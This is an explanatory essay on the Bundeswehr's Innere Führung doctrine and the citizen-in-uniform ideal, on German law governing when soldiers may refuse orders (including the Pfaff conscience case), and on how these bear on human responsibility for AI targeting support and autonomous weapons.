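# Innere Führung, the citizen in uniform and human judgment in automated warfare

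## What Innere Führung is and where it came from

Innere Führung is the leadership doctrine of the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. The term literally means "inner leadership", but the German parliament's *The principles of Innere Führung* translates it as "leadership and civic education". The doctrine covers how officers treat the people under them, what soldiers learn about politics and law, and how much soldiers' own judgment counts when they are given an order. Its standard is the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, and its model soldier is the "citizen in uniform".

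West German planners developed the doctrine in the 1950s, long before soldiers had to decide how far to trust a computer's advice. Officials now apply it to that question too. In the foreword to the Bundeswehr's *Handbuch Innere Führung*, published in October 2023, the staff of the Centre for Innere Führung predict that artificial intelligence combined with robotics will revolutionise warfare, and insist that human responsibility for the use of new weapons must remain indivisible. On its website, the Bundeswehr (2026) says that people should continue to make the important decisions, with AI systems supporting them. Whether a doctrine about soldiers can help keep humans responsible in this way depends on what it contains and on the kind of failure its founders meant to prevent.

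### Himmerod and Baudissin

In October 1950 fifteen military experts, all former officers of Hitler's Wehrmacht, met in secret at Himmerod, a monastery in the Eifel hills. West Germany had no army, but the Cold War had made one thinkable again. The group's paper, now known as the Himmerod memorandum, set out how such a force might contribute to the defence of western Europe. Major General Ansgar Meyer, who commands the Centre for Innere Führung, traces the foundation of the doctrine to chapter V of the memorandum. He writes in the Zeitschrift für Innere Führung's *70 Jahre Bundeswehr* (2025) that the chapter grew out of the experience of the Weimar Republic and the Third Reich.

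Those two experiences offered nearly opposite lessons. The Reichswehr, the small army of the Weimar Republic, had kept the outlook of the Kaiser's time and lived as a "state within the state", more loyal to itself than to any parliament. The BMVg's *Innere Führung* (2017), the defence ministry's regulation on the doctrine, describes the Wehrmacht as having increasingly become a willing tool of National Socialism. Its soldiers carried out criminal orders. Stricter obedience to the state would have corrected the Reichswehr's excessive independence but worsened the Wehrmacht's excessive obedience. The founders therefore tied both the institution and the individual soldier to the constitution. The army answers to elected politicians, and the soldier obeys as someone with rights and a conscience.

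This answer is most closely associated with Wolf Graf von Baudissin, a former Wehrmacht staff officer who took part at Himmerod and later became a Bundeswehr general. According to the historian Bald (2002), in *Die Reform der Bundeswehr und eine zeitgemäße Innere Führung*, Baudissin saw the work as a "fourth beginning". Three earlier attempts to give Germany a liberal military had failed: the Prussian reforms after 1806, the plans of the Frankfurt parliament of 1848, and the Weimar constitution of 1919.

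Baudissin drew most on the Prussian attempt at reform. General Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who rebuilt Prussia's army after Napoleon crushed it in 1806, held that all citizens of a state are its born defenders. He and the other reformers curbed degrading punishments and opened officers' posts to commoners, reasoning that people fight better for a state in which they have a stake. The restored monarchies then let the project lapse. Baudissin said in October 1950 that the aim was to take up the reform that had "got stuck" in 1819. Bald traces the phrase "citizen in uniform" to Scharnhorst.

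How new all this was is still disputed. Eva Högl, then the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, wrote in 2023 that a clear break with the Wehrmacht was a basic condition for everyone at Himmerod. Her *Staatsbürger in Uniform* treats the memorandum as the blueprint for both the Bundeswehr and its doctrine. Bald finds few reform aims in it and a good deal of attachment to the legend of a "clean" Wehrmacht. Bald also considers the name "Innere Führung" a concession to traditionalists, who pushed it through in 1953 on the model of a 1942 Wehrmacht term, *inneres Gefüge* ("inner structure"). Meyer points to one chapter, which fits Bald's reading somewhat better than Högl's. Reform seems to have been one part of a paper about raising an army, and Baudissin's side had to fight for it afterwards.

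The dispute over the reform continued in the barracks after the first 101 soldiers of the Bundeswehr entered service on 12 November 1955. Högl recounts that in the early years instructors often went on using Wehrmacht methods. Recruits died in training, and some superiors dismissed the new doctrine as a way of making soldiers soft. Parliament wrote much of the reform into the military laws of the 1950s but never passed a law on Innere Führung itself. The statute on the parliamentary commissioner names the "principles of Innere Führung" but does not define them, and the definition has come from the ministry.

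### What the regulation demands

The defence ministry's regulation on Innere Führung is numbered A-2600/1, though older texts cite it as ZDv 10/1. Its chapter on principles still opens with a sentence that an earlier ministry brochure, *Innere Führung*, quotes under the old number: through Innere Führung, the Bundeswehr realises the values and norms of the Basic Law. Version 2 took effect on 6 November 2017, with a review due by 5 November 2022. The ministry does not appear to have published a successor, so the regulation in force predates most of the current debate about military AI.

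In it the BMVg sets the doctrine four aims.

- *Legitimation* means giving soldiers ethical, legal and political reasons for what they do, so that the purpose of a mission makes sense to them.
- *Integration* means keeping the army inside state and society.
- *Motivation* covers discipline and cohesion, but also the readiness to take responsibility and to practise "obedience guided by conscience".
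- The last aim is an internal order that follows the law and still works in the field.

The ministry promises that the doctrine secures both maximum military performance and maximum freedom for soldiers. It cannot maximize both when they conflict, and the same text lists basic rights that military law restricts.

Superiors have heavier duties than other soldiers. They may give orders only for official purposes and within international law, statute and service regulations, and they are responsible for the orders they give. Ten guiding sentences, written in the first person for younger leaders, include the pledge that "I am bound by law, statute and my conscience". The ministry holds that anyone who wants to lead people must like people. It expects superiors to explain why a task is necessary, consult affected soldiers before important decisions where possible, ask for advice and admit mistakes.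 They should also check how subordinates carry out orders and lead mainly by mission command, which means setting the aim and letting subordinates decide how to reach it.

The ministry wants subordinates to obey, and it quotes the statute requiring soldiers to carry out orders to the best of their ability, "completely, conscientiously and immediately". The law limits that duty. Within those limits, the ministry hopes for what it calls acting from insight, meaning that soldiers pursue a task because they understand its purpose. Soldiers must tell the truth in official matters, accept that elected politicians outrank generals, and inform themselves about politics. They are also expected to sharpen their conscience and develop a capacity for moral judgment.

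Two further provisions matter for weapons and software. First, the principles apply in every situation, "from barracks duty to combat" at the risk of one's life, so they bind an officer choosing targets as much as a sergeant running a barrack room. Second, the ministry declares the core of the doctrine unchangeable but expects practical fields, such as training and organisation, to adapt to new technical conditions. Meyer, in the Zeitschrift für Innere Führung, describes that core as a view of the human being based on basic rights and the firm place of the army in state and society. On that reading, the Bundeswehr may change almost anything about how a staff works, provided the role of the people in it remains consistent with that view of the human being.

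### The citizen in uniform

The BMVg defines the citizen in uniform as a soldier who must be a free personality, act as a responsible citizen and stay ready for the mission. Such a soldier thinks independently, is personally responsible for his or her actions and keeps civic rights, with some limits. Soldiers can vote, stand for election and file complaints, but they cannot file complaints jointly. They may have to live in barracks, and they must show restraint in what they say.

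The regulation uses "citizen in uniform" in two senses. One paragraph applies it to all soldiers of the Bundeswehr, because the constitution applies to them everywhere. Another uses it for an ideal type, which an actual soldier can fall short of. Soldiers keep the status when the army buys new software, but a soldier who has stopped thinking no longer meets the ideal, even while keeping every right on the list.

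The ideal also differs from three better-known figures. A conscript serves because the law compels him to, which doesn't determine what kind of soldier he becomes. The Wehrmacht was largely a conscript army, and Bald notes that conscription in Germany long went together with an anti-democratic military. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, but the regulation holds every citizen responsible for the commonwealth with or without it. A volunteer professional has chosen the work and mastered it. But the Reichswehr consisted of long-serving volunteers, many of them very good at their jobs, and it was the standard example of a state within the state. Neither conscription nor voluntary service had protected Germany from the failures the founders had in mind.

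The merely law-abiding soldier, who carries out lawful orders, refuses criminal ones and breaks no regulation, comes closest to the citizen in uniform. Suppose a lieutenant lawfully orders a section to search a row of houses for weapons. Both soldiers search them, but the citizen in uniform also knows what the search is for, notices when it has stopped serving that purpose, and says so. In the Bundeswehr handbook, the Centre's staff go further and want soldiers to depart from an order that plainly no longer fits the situation. On most days an observer could not tell the two soldiers apart, because they differ more in attention and understanding than in what they do. This makes the ideal hard to inspect and easy to lose without anyone noticing.

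### Who carries the doctrine

Soldiers learn Innere Führung day to day mainly from their superiors, whose example the ministry treats as decisive. Military chaplains also teach classes on ethical and personal questions, which the ministry calls indispensable. The Centre for Innere Führung in Koblenz is the specialised institution. The Bundeswehr's *Das Zentrum Innere Führung* (2024) lists its tasks as developing the doctrine, turning strategic guidance into practice, training leaders and providing coaching. The Bundeswehr's *Factsheet Zentrum Innere Führung* (2024) puts its staff at 220. The centre celebrated its seventieth anniversary in October 2026. According to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Breuer* (2026), General Carsten Breuer, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking soldier, used the occasion to argue that values and readiness for war do not conflict. In the 2023 handbook, Breuer had similarly called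 for soldiers who want to win and for responsibility at the lowest possible level.

The parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, the *Wehrbeauftragte*, stands outside the chain of command. Article 45b of the Basic Law creates the office, which helps the Bundestag supervise the military. Any soldier who believes someone has violated a basic right or disregarded a principle of Innere Führung may write to the commissioner without going through superiors. By Högl's count, the office handled 4,000 cases in 2022, including 2,343 personal petitions, and made 70 visits to troops.

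The commissioner's office deals mostly with how soldiers treat one another in its work on Innere Führung. That chapter of the Bundestag's *Jahresbericht 2025*, the commissioner's annual report, includes comradeship, basic training, breaches of the democratic order, sexual offences and accidents. Drones and the digitisation of land operations appear in the chapter on equipment. This suggests that the office treats drones as a matter of supply rather than leadership, though a table of contents is weak evidence. Anyone who wants the doctrine to govern targeting software has to connect two subjects that the report covers in separate chapters.

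### The machines in question

The Bundeswehr's assurance that people will make "the important decisions" means different things for different machines, and public debate often runs them together.

A *decision support system* is software that sorts data and proposes targets or courses of action to a human, who decides. For example, a brigade staff might receive several hundred drone pictures overnight. The software marks nine objects as probable artillery and ranks them by threat. An officer orders fire on two of them, or on none. The software doesn't fire, but it determines which nine objects the officer looks at.

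An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a ship's crew switches the close-range defence gun to automatic because missiles may be on the way. When the radar detects a fast incoming object, the gun turns and fires before anyone on the bridge could react. The gun is autonomous because no human picks the particular target. It does not need artificial intelligence in the modern sense, since fairly simple rules about speed and direction are enough.

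A *loitering munition* is a drone with a warhead that searches or waits over an area and destroys itself when it strikes its target. The term applies whether a human or software selects the target. For example, an infantry platoon might launch one over a wood where it suspects there is a mortar. The drone circles for half an hour until the operator spots the mortar on the video feed and steers the drone into it. Here a human selects the target, but if the same drone had software that recognised mortars and attacked them unaided, it would also be an autonomous weapon system.

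The phrases *in the loop* and *on the loop* describe the human's place in that selection. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Once the drone over the wood has recognised a vehicle and reported it, in the first arrangement it keeps circling until the operator presses a button, while in the second it attacks after ten seconds unless the operator cancels. If the enemy jams the radio link or the operator is busy with another screen, the drone will not attack in the first arrangement but will in the second.

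## When a German soldier may or must refuse an order

Germany's rules on military obedience are in three statutes and one article of the constitution. The Soldiers Act (*Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1956) covers the duties of superiors and subordinates. The Military Penal Code covers disobedience and offences that soldiers commit on orders, and the Code of Crimes against International Law covers war crimes and similar offences. Article 4 of the Basic Law protects freedom of conscience. These laws were written for cases in which one person gives an order and another receives it. But when an operator has ten seconds to cancel a drone's attack, it is unclear who, if anyone, has ordered what.

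### What counts as an order

Section 2 of the Military Penal Code, the *Wehrstrafgesetz (WStG)*, defines an order as an instruction to behave in a particular way that a military superior gives to a subordinate with a claim to obedience. The superior can give it in writing, orally or in some other way, and for a single case or in general. A hand signal can therefore be an order, as can a tasking that a commander sends to a tablet or a standing instruction that a crew reads at the start of each shift. The government's draft, as printed by the Bundestag, required an order that was neither written nor oral to be "recognisable", but the final text omits that word.

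Judges look more closely at who gave the instruction and whether that person demanded obedience. *Strenger Verweis wegen Einfahrens in einen für den Verkehr gesperrten Bereich* (2022), a decision of Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht), concerns a junior soldier who drove a bus with 32 passengers across a military training area. The satnav had failed, and a sergeant major beside him was navigating by phone. The driver steered round two half-barriers with a sign warning of live fire. About 1.5 kilometres further on, he came to a second barrier and turned the bus round. The sergeant major decided they would go on anyway, the two men moved the barrier aside, and the bus crossed a firing range two minutes after the first live round.

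The court found no order at either barrier. At the half-barriers the two men were still working out the route together, so even a remark like "keep straight on" would have been advice. For a remark to count as an order, an objective observer must be able to see that a superior is demanding obedience and not just voicing an expectation. At the second barrier the sergeant major did demand obedience, but he was not the driver's superior. He belonged to a different unit, and no rule gave him authority over the navigation. The judges excused the driver for the second barrier because he had believed the sergeant major was in command and had no reason to doubt it. They gave the driver a severe reprimand for the half-barriers, which he had seen and said nothing about.

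Section 10 of the Soldiers Act makes superiors responsible for their orders. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht interprets this as transferring responsibility from the subordinate to the superior. Two soldiers who act by agreement are both responsible, but when one orders the other to act, the superior in principle bears the responsibility alone.

Under section 4 of the *Code of Crimes against International Law* (2002), a commander who does not stop a subordinate from committing a crime under the code faces the same punishment as the subordinate. Anyone who actually exercises command in a unit counts as a commander, even without formal rank.

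### Binding, non-binding and forbidden orders

German soldiers must obey most orders, including many unlawful ones. An order can oblige a soldier to commit a regulatory offence, such as breaking a traffic rule. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis; wiederholte Verweigerung von Befehlen zu COVID-19-Impfung* (2025) repeats that a soldier may not refuse an order merely because he considers it unlawful. Other countries have different rules. *Role of Commanders*, a comparison by DCAF, a Geneva centre that advises on the control of armed forces, reports that British service personnel have to obey only lawful orders, while Finnish and Irish soldiers must obey unless an order is clearly or manifestly unlawful.

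A *non-binding order* is one that a German soldier need not obey. Section 11(1) of the Soldiers Act covers orders that violate human dignity and orders that serve no official purpose. The government's original bill dealt only with criminal orders. Slides that Bundeswehr instructors use at an air force school for non-commissioned officers give the examples of humiliating a soldier and telling one to clean the boss's private car. The courts have added orders that no one can reasonably expect a soldier to carry out, such as those that put subordinates in danger out of all proportion to the order's purpose. If the sergeant major had been the driver's superior, his instruction to cross a live firing range to save time would have been non-binding for that reason.

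The soldier may still obey a non-binding order. If he does so without committing a crime, only the superior is responsible for it. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht took this from the drafters of the Soldiers Act, who wanted obedience to normally carry no risk for the soldier so that the military could act fast.

A *forbidden order* is one that the soldier must not obey. Under section 11(2), an order is forbidden if carrying it out would be a criminal offence, such as shooting a prisoner. Bundeswehr teaching slides list serious breaches of international law alongside crimes, but this makes little practical difference because most such breaches are crimes under the 2002 code.

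A soldier who obeys a forbidden order is guilty only if he realised that he was committing a crime or if this was obvious from the circumstances he knew. Section 5 of the Military Penal Code applies the same standard in criminal trials and allows a milder sentence where the soldier's situation reduces his guilt. For the crime to count as obvious, the drafters required that any reasonable person in the soldier's position would have seen it beyond doubt. The question also arises outside combat. Germany's highest criminal court considered the standard in BGH (2009), a case about mock hostage-takings in which soldiers degraded their subordinates.

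Section 3 of the *Code of Crimes against International Law* has a similar rule for war crimes. It excuses someone who acted on a military order, or on a directive that was just as binding in practice, if he did not recognise that it was unlawful and its unlawfulness was not obvious. The excuse does not apply to genocide or crimes against humanity. Even when the person is excused, the act remains unlawful. The court in the bus case reasoned that a superior's order cannot make an unlawful act lawful, because the victim would then lose the right to self-defence whenever a subordinate carried out the act instead of the superior.

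The penal rules on disobedience mirror these categories. Sections 19 to 21 of the Military Penal Code punish several forms of it. Section 20, for example, covers soldiers who defy an order openly or persist after a superior has repeated it. Under section 22, a soldier who disobeys a non-binding order does not act unlawfully, even if he wrongly thought it was binding. He can be punished for the opposite mistake, refusing a binding order that he thinks is non-binding. If he refuses because he wrongly believes that obeying would be a crime, he escapes punishment as long as he is not to blame for the error. The test is stricter if he wrongly believes that the order is non-binding for some other reason. He then escapes punishment only if he could not have avoided the error and could not reasonably have been expected to file a complaint instead.

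*Refusal on grounds of conscience* differs from both because it depends on the soldier, not on whether the order violates human dignity, lacks an official purpose or is criminal. The order is lawful, or at least binding, and everyone else in the unit has to carry it out, but this soldier cannot because obeying would violate his conscience. If the courts accept his claim, they treat the order as non-binding for him, which is one reason people confuse the categories.

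Paragraph 1 of Article 4 declares freedom of conscience inviolable. Paragraph 3 contains the better-known right to refuse armed service altogether as a conscientious objector. According to an article from the Humanistische Union, a German civil rights organisation, the Constitutional Court does not let the state weigh the core of paragraph 3 against military need, even in war. The right covers any activity directly connected with the use of weapons of war, judged by the weapons technology of the time. By that wording, a conscript at a targeting terminal should be as well protected as one with a rifle. Paragraph 1 applies to a soldier who is willing to serve but objects to a particular order, as an officer did in 2003.

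### The case of Major Pfaff

In April 2003, a few weeks after American and British forces invaded Iraq, Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on a Bundeswehr software project. Pfaff was a career soldier and remained willing to fight, but he considered the Iraq war illegal and feared that the software would support it.

Hebeler's 2006 commentary on the judgment, *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, describes what Pfaff did about his doubts. He spoke to a military chaplain, an army doctor, the parliamentary commissioner and his disciplinary superior. He also had a Bundeswehr hospital examine his mental health. The superior said he could not rule out that the software would support German participation in the war, and declined to discuss whether the war was legal. The order remained in force, and a military disciplinary court demoted Pfaff to captain.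 He appealed.

On 21 June 2005 the Federal Administrative Court acquitted him (case 2 WD 12.04). According to Hebeler, this was the first time judges had agreed with a soldier that, because of his conscience, an order did not bind him.

The judges began with the Soldiers Act, which obliges soldiers to carry out orders "conscientiously". They took the word to mean that a soldier must think about what he is doing, so conscience is part of the duty to obey rather than an exception to it. They then held that a soldier who has not become a conscientious objector under paragraph 3 keeps the protection of paragraph 1 in military matters.

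The test came from earlier case law, which defines a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, made in terms of good and evil, that a person in a given situation experiences as unconditionally binding and could not act against without serious distress. The courts ask whether the conflict is serious and reaches the core of the person, whatever its subject, but they grant nobody a general right to live by his own rules.

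Pfaff met the test. He had struggled with the question for some time and had looked for counterarguments to find out whether he was completely wrong. His doubts were legal at first, but he came to see international law as setting an ethical minimum, and so to regard supporting the war as evil as well as illegal.

The court still had to weigh Pfaff's conscience against Article 65a of the Basic Law, which gives the defence minister command of the armed forces. It tried to preserve as much of both as possible by giving each side duties. Soldiers must report a conflict of conscience promptly, not at the most disruptive moment, and press for a quick solution. Superiors must take the conflict seriously and give the soldier the relevant facts as fully as they can. They should also offer alternatives that spare the soldier's conscience. Baudisch (2006), in *Germany v. N*, summarises the result as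 a right to be offered tasks unrelated to the war. Pfaff's superiors had done little to meet these duties. They thought they weren't competent to explain the legal questions, but the judges found that doing so was part of their job.

Some newspapers feared that the judgment would let soldiers refuse any order they disliked. The military lawyer Dau thought that Pfaff had shown only legal objections and no crisis of conscience. Another critic, Schafranek, argued that the Bundeswehr's ability to function should come first where a refusal would substantially impair it. Hebeler, who reports these objections, accepts neither Dau's nor Schafranek's and defends the outcome, but he objects to the court's reasoning. Nearly thirty of the judgment's 126 pages discuss whether the Iraq war was legal, which the court did not need to decide under its own test. That test was whether Pfaff's conflict of conscience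 was real. His legal doubts could make the conflict more credible if they were not absurd, but they did not have to be correct.

Baudisch ties the result more closely to the war, describing it as one that Pfaff "reasonably believed to be illegal". If later cases require a reasonable belief, a soldier will have to persuade judges that there are reasonable grounds for his view of the war or the weapon, not only that he holds it sincerely and seriously. Hebeler's view follows better from the test, though a soldier with a far-fetched belief would be unwise to rely on it.

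Hebeler also doubts that Article 65a can limit a freedom that the constitution grants without reservation, because the article mainly settles who commands. The court may therefore have given the military too much on this point. Hebeler thinks poor personnel management decided the case. Superiors could have engaged with Pfaff's doubts, and nobody seems to have checked whether he could be moved to other work. Better management might have kept the case out of court. On this reading, the judgment is considerably narrower than some of its admirers thought. Narr (2006) celebrated it in *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden und der Freiheit zum Ungehorsam* as freedom of conscience in place of blind obedience, and a review in vorgänge (2017) called its importance for soldiers' rights epochal.

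### How far conscience goes after Pfaff

The defence ministry responded with internal guidance for its legal advisers and law teachers. The Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* (2007) quotes the ministry as wanting to minimise the effects of such refusals on readiness while still respecting freedom of conscience. Opposition members of parliament objected to other passages, which appear in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Leitfaden der Bundeswehr zum Umgang mit Gewissensentscheidungen* (2006). In one, the ministry wrote that soldiers with legal doubts about a political decision must follow their employer's view of the law. The government replied that the quotation was out of context and that the guidance later dealt with conscience in detail. It declined to say whether it shared the court's doubts about the Iraq war.

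The courts still cite the Pfaff judgment, but they apply the test strictly. The 2025 case concerned a petty officer who had refused two orders to be vaccinated against COVID-19 and later called this a decision of conscience. He told the judges that blind obedience no longer existed, that a soldier had to think even when ordered to fire in combat, and that the human being was the last authority. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht upheld his dismissal, which also rested on an abusive letter to his superior. The judges took his statement as a claim that he had a personal right to make the final decision, whether or not an order was binding. They held that his worry about his own health was not distress of conscience. Unlike Pfaff, he had consulted hardly anyone before refusing and had filed no complaint.

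The petty officer's words sound much like what officials say about artificial intelligence, that a human must have the last word, but officials mean the last word over a machine. German law gives a subordinate the last word over a superior only in the limited cases above. In the 2023 handbook, Bundeswehr staff nevertheless list refusal for reasons of conscience among the freedoms that show how much the institution trusts its soldiers. A soldier at a targeting screen may be dealing with a machine and a superior at once.

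### When software proposes the target

German courts do not appear to have ruled on whether a machine's output can be an order. Under section 2 of the Military Penal Code it should not count as one, because only a superior can give an order, and a superior is someone with legal authority to command the soldier. An experienced sergeant major did not qualify in the bus case, and a program has a weaker claim than he did, since it holds no rank or post and nobody could discipline it for a bad order.

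A defence lawyer might argue that a system's proposals fall under section 3 of the 2002 code, which refers to directives that are as binding as orders in practice. Soldiers who had followed the proposals without exception for months might well feel bound by them. The argument would still be weak, because a directive has to come from a person.

A software proposal is not an order, so a soldier can ignore it without disobeying anyone. It also doesn't give him the protection that an order would. If he acts on a proposal and fires when no superior has ordered the attack, he has made the decision himself and answers for it.

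An operator might mistake the software's proposal for the commander's order if a display showed both in the same red box. He could then ask to be excused on the same ground as the bus driver who took a sergeant major for his superior. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht expects more careful checking the graver the act and the more time there is to think, so the excuse would be harder to win after a killing than after a wrong turn. If it succeeded, though, the operator would not be guilty, and the commander would have ordered nothing.

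Most automated attacks result from a human order. What the soldier can refuse depends on what that order was and when the superior gave it.

### A superior passes the proposal on as an order

Suppose the software marks a lorry as a rocket launcher, and a captain reads the screen and orders a drone crew to destroy it. This is an order like any other. The captain is responsible for it and cannot pass that responsibility to the software. The crew must obey unless the order is non-binding or forbidden, or unless one of them has a valid claim of conscience.

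The crew may know very little, and they are guilty of obeying a forbidden order only if they recognise the crime or if it is obvious from what they know. The less the software shows them of its reasons, the less likely a crime is to be obvious to them. An opaque system therefore makes the crew safer from prosecution and weakens the check that section 11(2) was meant to provide.

Now suppose the crew's video shows a red cross on the lorry's roof, which the captain does not know about. In the bus case the judges set out a rule for this, relying on a criminal judgment from 1964. A soldier who realises that a superior is mistaken about the facts, and might not have given the order otherwise, must tell him if this is readily possible. The duty applies above all where silence would create danger, and it comes from the word "conscientiously", on which the judges also relied in Pfaff's case. The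 bus driver had seen the half-barriers while the sergeant major was looking at his phone. A drone operator who can see what a captain's target list leaves out is in a similar position, and he can be liable for the consequences if he says nothing and fires.

The case is hardest when nothing in the video looks wrong, but the crew remember that the software mistook two milk lorries for launchers last week. The order is not obviously criminal, but it may carry a risk of negligent killing, and German lawyers disagree about whether such a "dangerous order" is binding. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht settled the question only for orders that put the subordinates themselves in extreme danger, not for those that endanger civilians on the road. The crew should certainly object, but if the captain insists, they cannot be sure that the courts would back a refusal.

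A soldier could appeal to conscience, but after the 2025 judgment his wording matters. The judges held that a decision about what is expedient, however earnest, is not a decision of conscience, and they treated the petty officer's refusal as a disagreement about medical risk. A soldier who says only that the error rate is too high risks the same ruling. He would have to explain that he considers it wrong to kill people on evidence that unreliable. He would still have a much stronger case than the petty officer, who was afraid for himself.

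### The operator must confirm

With a human in the loop, whether withholding confirmation counts as refusing an order depends almost entirely on the wording of the standing order. A commander might order the operator to compare each proposal with the video and to confirm it only if satisfied that the target is military. That order requires a check but leaves the result open, so an operator who withholds confirmation has carried it out. He has refused nothing and therefore needs neither Article 4 nor any exception in section 11.

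Because the operator is free to decide, confirming the target is his own choice. The commander has not ordered him to attack this particular lorry, so it is hard to see how the commander could bear the responsibility alone. The two are closer to soldiers who act by agreement and share responsibility. Legally, this holds even if the operator hardly looked at the target, which automation bias makes likely.

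Another commander might order the operator to confirm every target that the software rates above 90 percent unless a protected emblem is visible. This is a general order to attack a class of targets (see section 2). An operator who holds back because a target "looks odd" is disobeying and must justify himself, like the drone crew. Much of the responsibility shifts to the commander who set the threshold. An outside observer would still count both operators as humans in the loop, because they sit at the same screen and press the same button.

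Superiors will often apply pressure less directly, for example by remarking that the other shift confirms forty targets an hour. By the standard of the bus case, this is an expectation and not an order, because no objective observer would take it as a demand for obedience. The operator may go on working slowly. If he speeds up and makes a fatal mistake, he cannot claim that anyone ordered him to work faster.

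### The system acts on earlier settings

At four in the morning, a commander orders a sergeant to launch several loitering munitions that can select their own targets. They are limited to a stretch of road, a period of six hours and three types of military vehicle. When refugees in old army lorries turn onto the road at nine, nobody gives a new order.

If the settings had been criminal, such as an instruction to attack everything that moved in a village, section 11(2) would have forbidden the sergeant to enter them at four. But they were reasonable when the commander chose them, so he was bound to obey. If he is still watching at nine and can stop the weapons, the duty to alert his superior applies again. He would have to refuse an order to let the weapons run once it was obvious that they were about to kill refugees. If the radio link is down, or if his shift ended at eight, he no longer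 has an order to refuse.

Command responsibility does not fill this gap easily. Section 4 of the 2002 code punishes superiors who fail to stop a subordinate, and a munition is not a subordinate. Prosecutors would have to build their case on which settings the commander chose at four o'clock, what he knew about the road and whether he arranged for anyone to watch it. Whether this can leave a killing for which nobody can fairly be held responsible is a moral question as well as a legal one.

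Soldiers have the most room to refuse on grounds of conscience, by contrast, in this kind of preparatory work. Pfaff worked far from any weapon, on software that might have supported a war, and his superior could not tell him whether it would. A soldier told to label training images for a targeting program, or to write the settings for next week's patrol, is in nearly the same position. He has time to ask what the work is for, and his superiors have time to answer or to give the job to somebody else. An operator with ten seconds left on a timer has no time for any of this. If he objects morally to confirming targets that a machine has chosen, the duty to speak up promptly means he has to do so before his shift begins.

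## The argument from personal responsibility to human control

Suppose the loitering munitions do kill the refugees at nine, although nobody acted wrongly at four. Supporters of Innere Führung want to prevent killings for which no soldier can answer, and they argue from the soldier's personal responsibility to human control. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Soldiers answer personally for the force they use.
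2. Nobody can answer for an act without understanding it and being able to do otherwise.
3. Some automated systems deprive soldiers of that understanding, of any alternative, or of both.
4. Such systems must therefore stay under human control.

So far the argument shows only that soldiers cannot answer for what some systems do, and a government might accept that in order to win a war. The case for human control also needs the premise that the Bundeswehr must not use force for which no soldier can answer. Supporters seldom state this premise outright, although much of the disagreement is about it.

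### Who asserts what

Most of the argument's parts appear in *Bundeswehr der Zukunft* (2023), a volume of essays on responsibility and artificial intelligence from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats. Högl and Jüngst give the fullest account of personal responsibility in *Innere Führung und Künstliche Intelligenz zusammen denken und gestalten*. They describe soldiers as subjects who answer for what they do, within the law and ultimately before their own conscience, rather than as objects who follow orders blindly. Bodemann and Popp, a major general and a lieutenant colonel, likewise call the individual conscience the final authority in *Innere Führung im Zeitalter der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, and say that AI cannot and must not replace it.

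Högl and Jüngst also explain why answering for an act requires understanding. Their example is Prometheus KI, crisis-warning software that a Bundeswehr command began testing in 2021. It cuts more than 10,000 reports a day to about 50, work that used to take soldiers several hours. Högl and Jüngst want soldiers to know which sources the software uses and by what criteria it selects reports, but do not expect them to master it. In their view, soldiers who do not understand even roughly how the program produces its picture of events cannot in good conscience base decisions on it. Bodemann and Popp find the same thought in Baudissin, who wrote in 1954 that the deadlier weapons become, the more they need people behind them who know what they are doing.

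The need for an alternative is clearest in *Verantwortungsvoller Umgang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, by Grübel (a member of the Bundestag) and Müller. They expect situations in which a soldier concludes that the machine is wrong and has to intervene. The soldier then needs enough confidence in his own judgment to act against the machine. They borrow a definition from an international panel of researchers, under which a human controls a system if he understands the situation well enough and has the means to intervene.

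The essays are more cautious about what automation takes away. Högl and Jüngst write that fully autonomous systems would make soldiers mere spectators who take note of a machine's decisions without influencing them and perhaps without understanding them. They call such systems "hard to reconcile" with the doctrine but do not call them incompatible. Bodemann and Popp similarly ask whether a given military AI tends to reduce soldiers from responsible subjects to objects with no chance to reflect.

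Bodemann and Popp say that if humans ceased to decide and to bear final responsibility, it would mean abandoning Innere Führung. Grübel and Müller start from much the same premises but conclude that AI in weapons is compatible with the doctrine as long as responsibility and control remain with humans, and that Germany should therefore use it.

Högl and Jüngst set one firm rule, that a human must make the final decision to use lethal weapons. They would otherwise decide case by case when and how far humans must be able to intervene. This approach fits their own example badly. An officer who orders fire based on 50 reports out of 10,000 has made the final decision, but whether she can answer for it may depend on the other 9,950. Their reasoning about Prometheus supports a stricter rule than the one they propose, and it applies to decision support systems as much as to autonomous weapon systems.

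### What answering for an act requires

Soldiers don't answer alone for everything they do. In German law, a binding order moves much of the responsibility to the superior. Grübel and Müller extend responsibility to ministers and members of parliament, who answer for the equipment they buy or fail to buy. Supporters of the argument can accept all this, because they are concerned with moral responsibility, which several people can bear for the same act. Baudissin thought it dangerous to see a soldier's responsibility only in functional and legal terms, because armed forces without conscience become capable of any violence. Wolfgang Koch, a computer scientist at the Fraunhofer institute FKIE, which does research for the armed forces, quotes this warning in the volume's closing essay, *Verantwortung und Künstliche Intelligenz*.

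Philosophers have disputed whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) describes people who decide for themselves to do something, without knowing that they could not have avoided it. The same can happen to an operator at a targeting screen. He studies the video, judges the vehicle to be military and presses the button, without knowing that the software would have fired two seconds later whatever he did. He could not have prevented the attack, yet he seems just as answerable for firing as he would be if the software could not fire without him.

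If Frankfurt is right, the operator is responsible because he acted on his own judgment, and the argument should be based on that. The argument still holds with this change, since a weapon that attacks while the operator is looking elsewhere is not acting on his judgment. But a cancel button then matters less than many people assume, because an operator who could have cancelled the attack but never looked at the video had an alternative without exercising any judgment.

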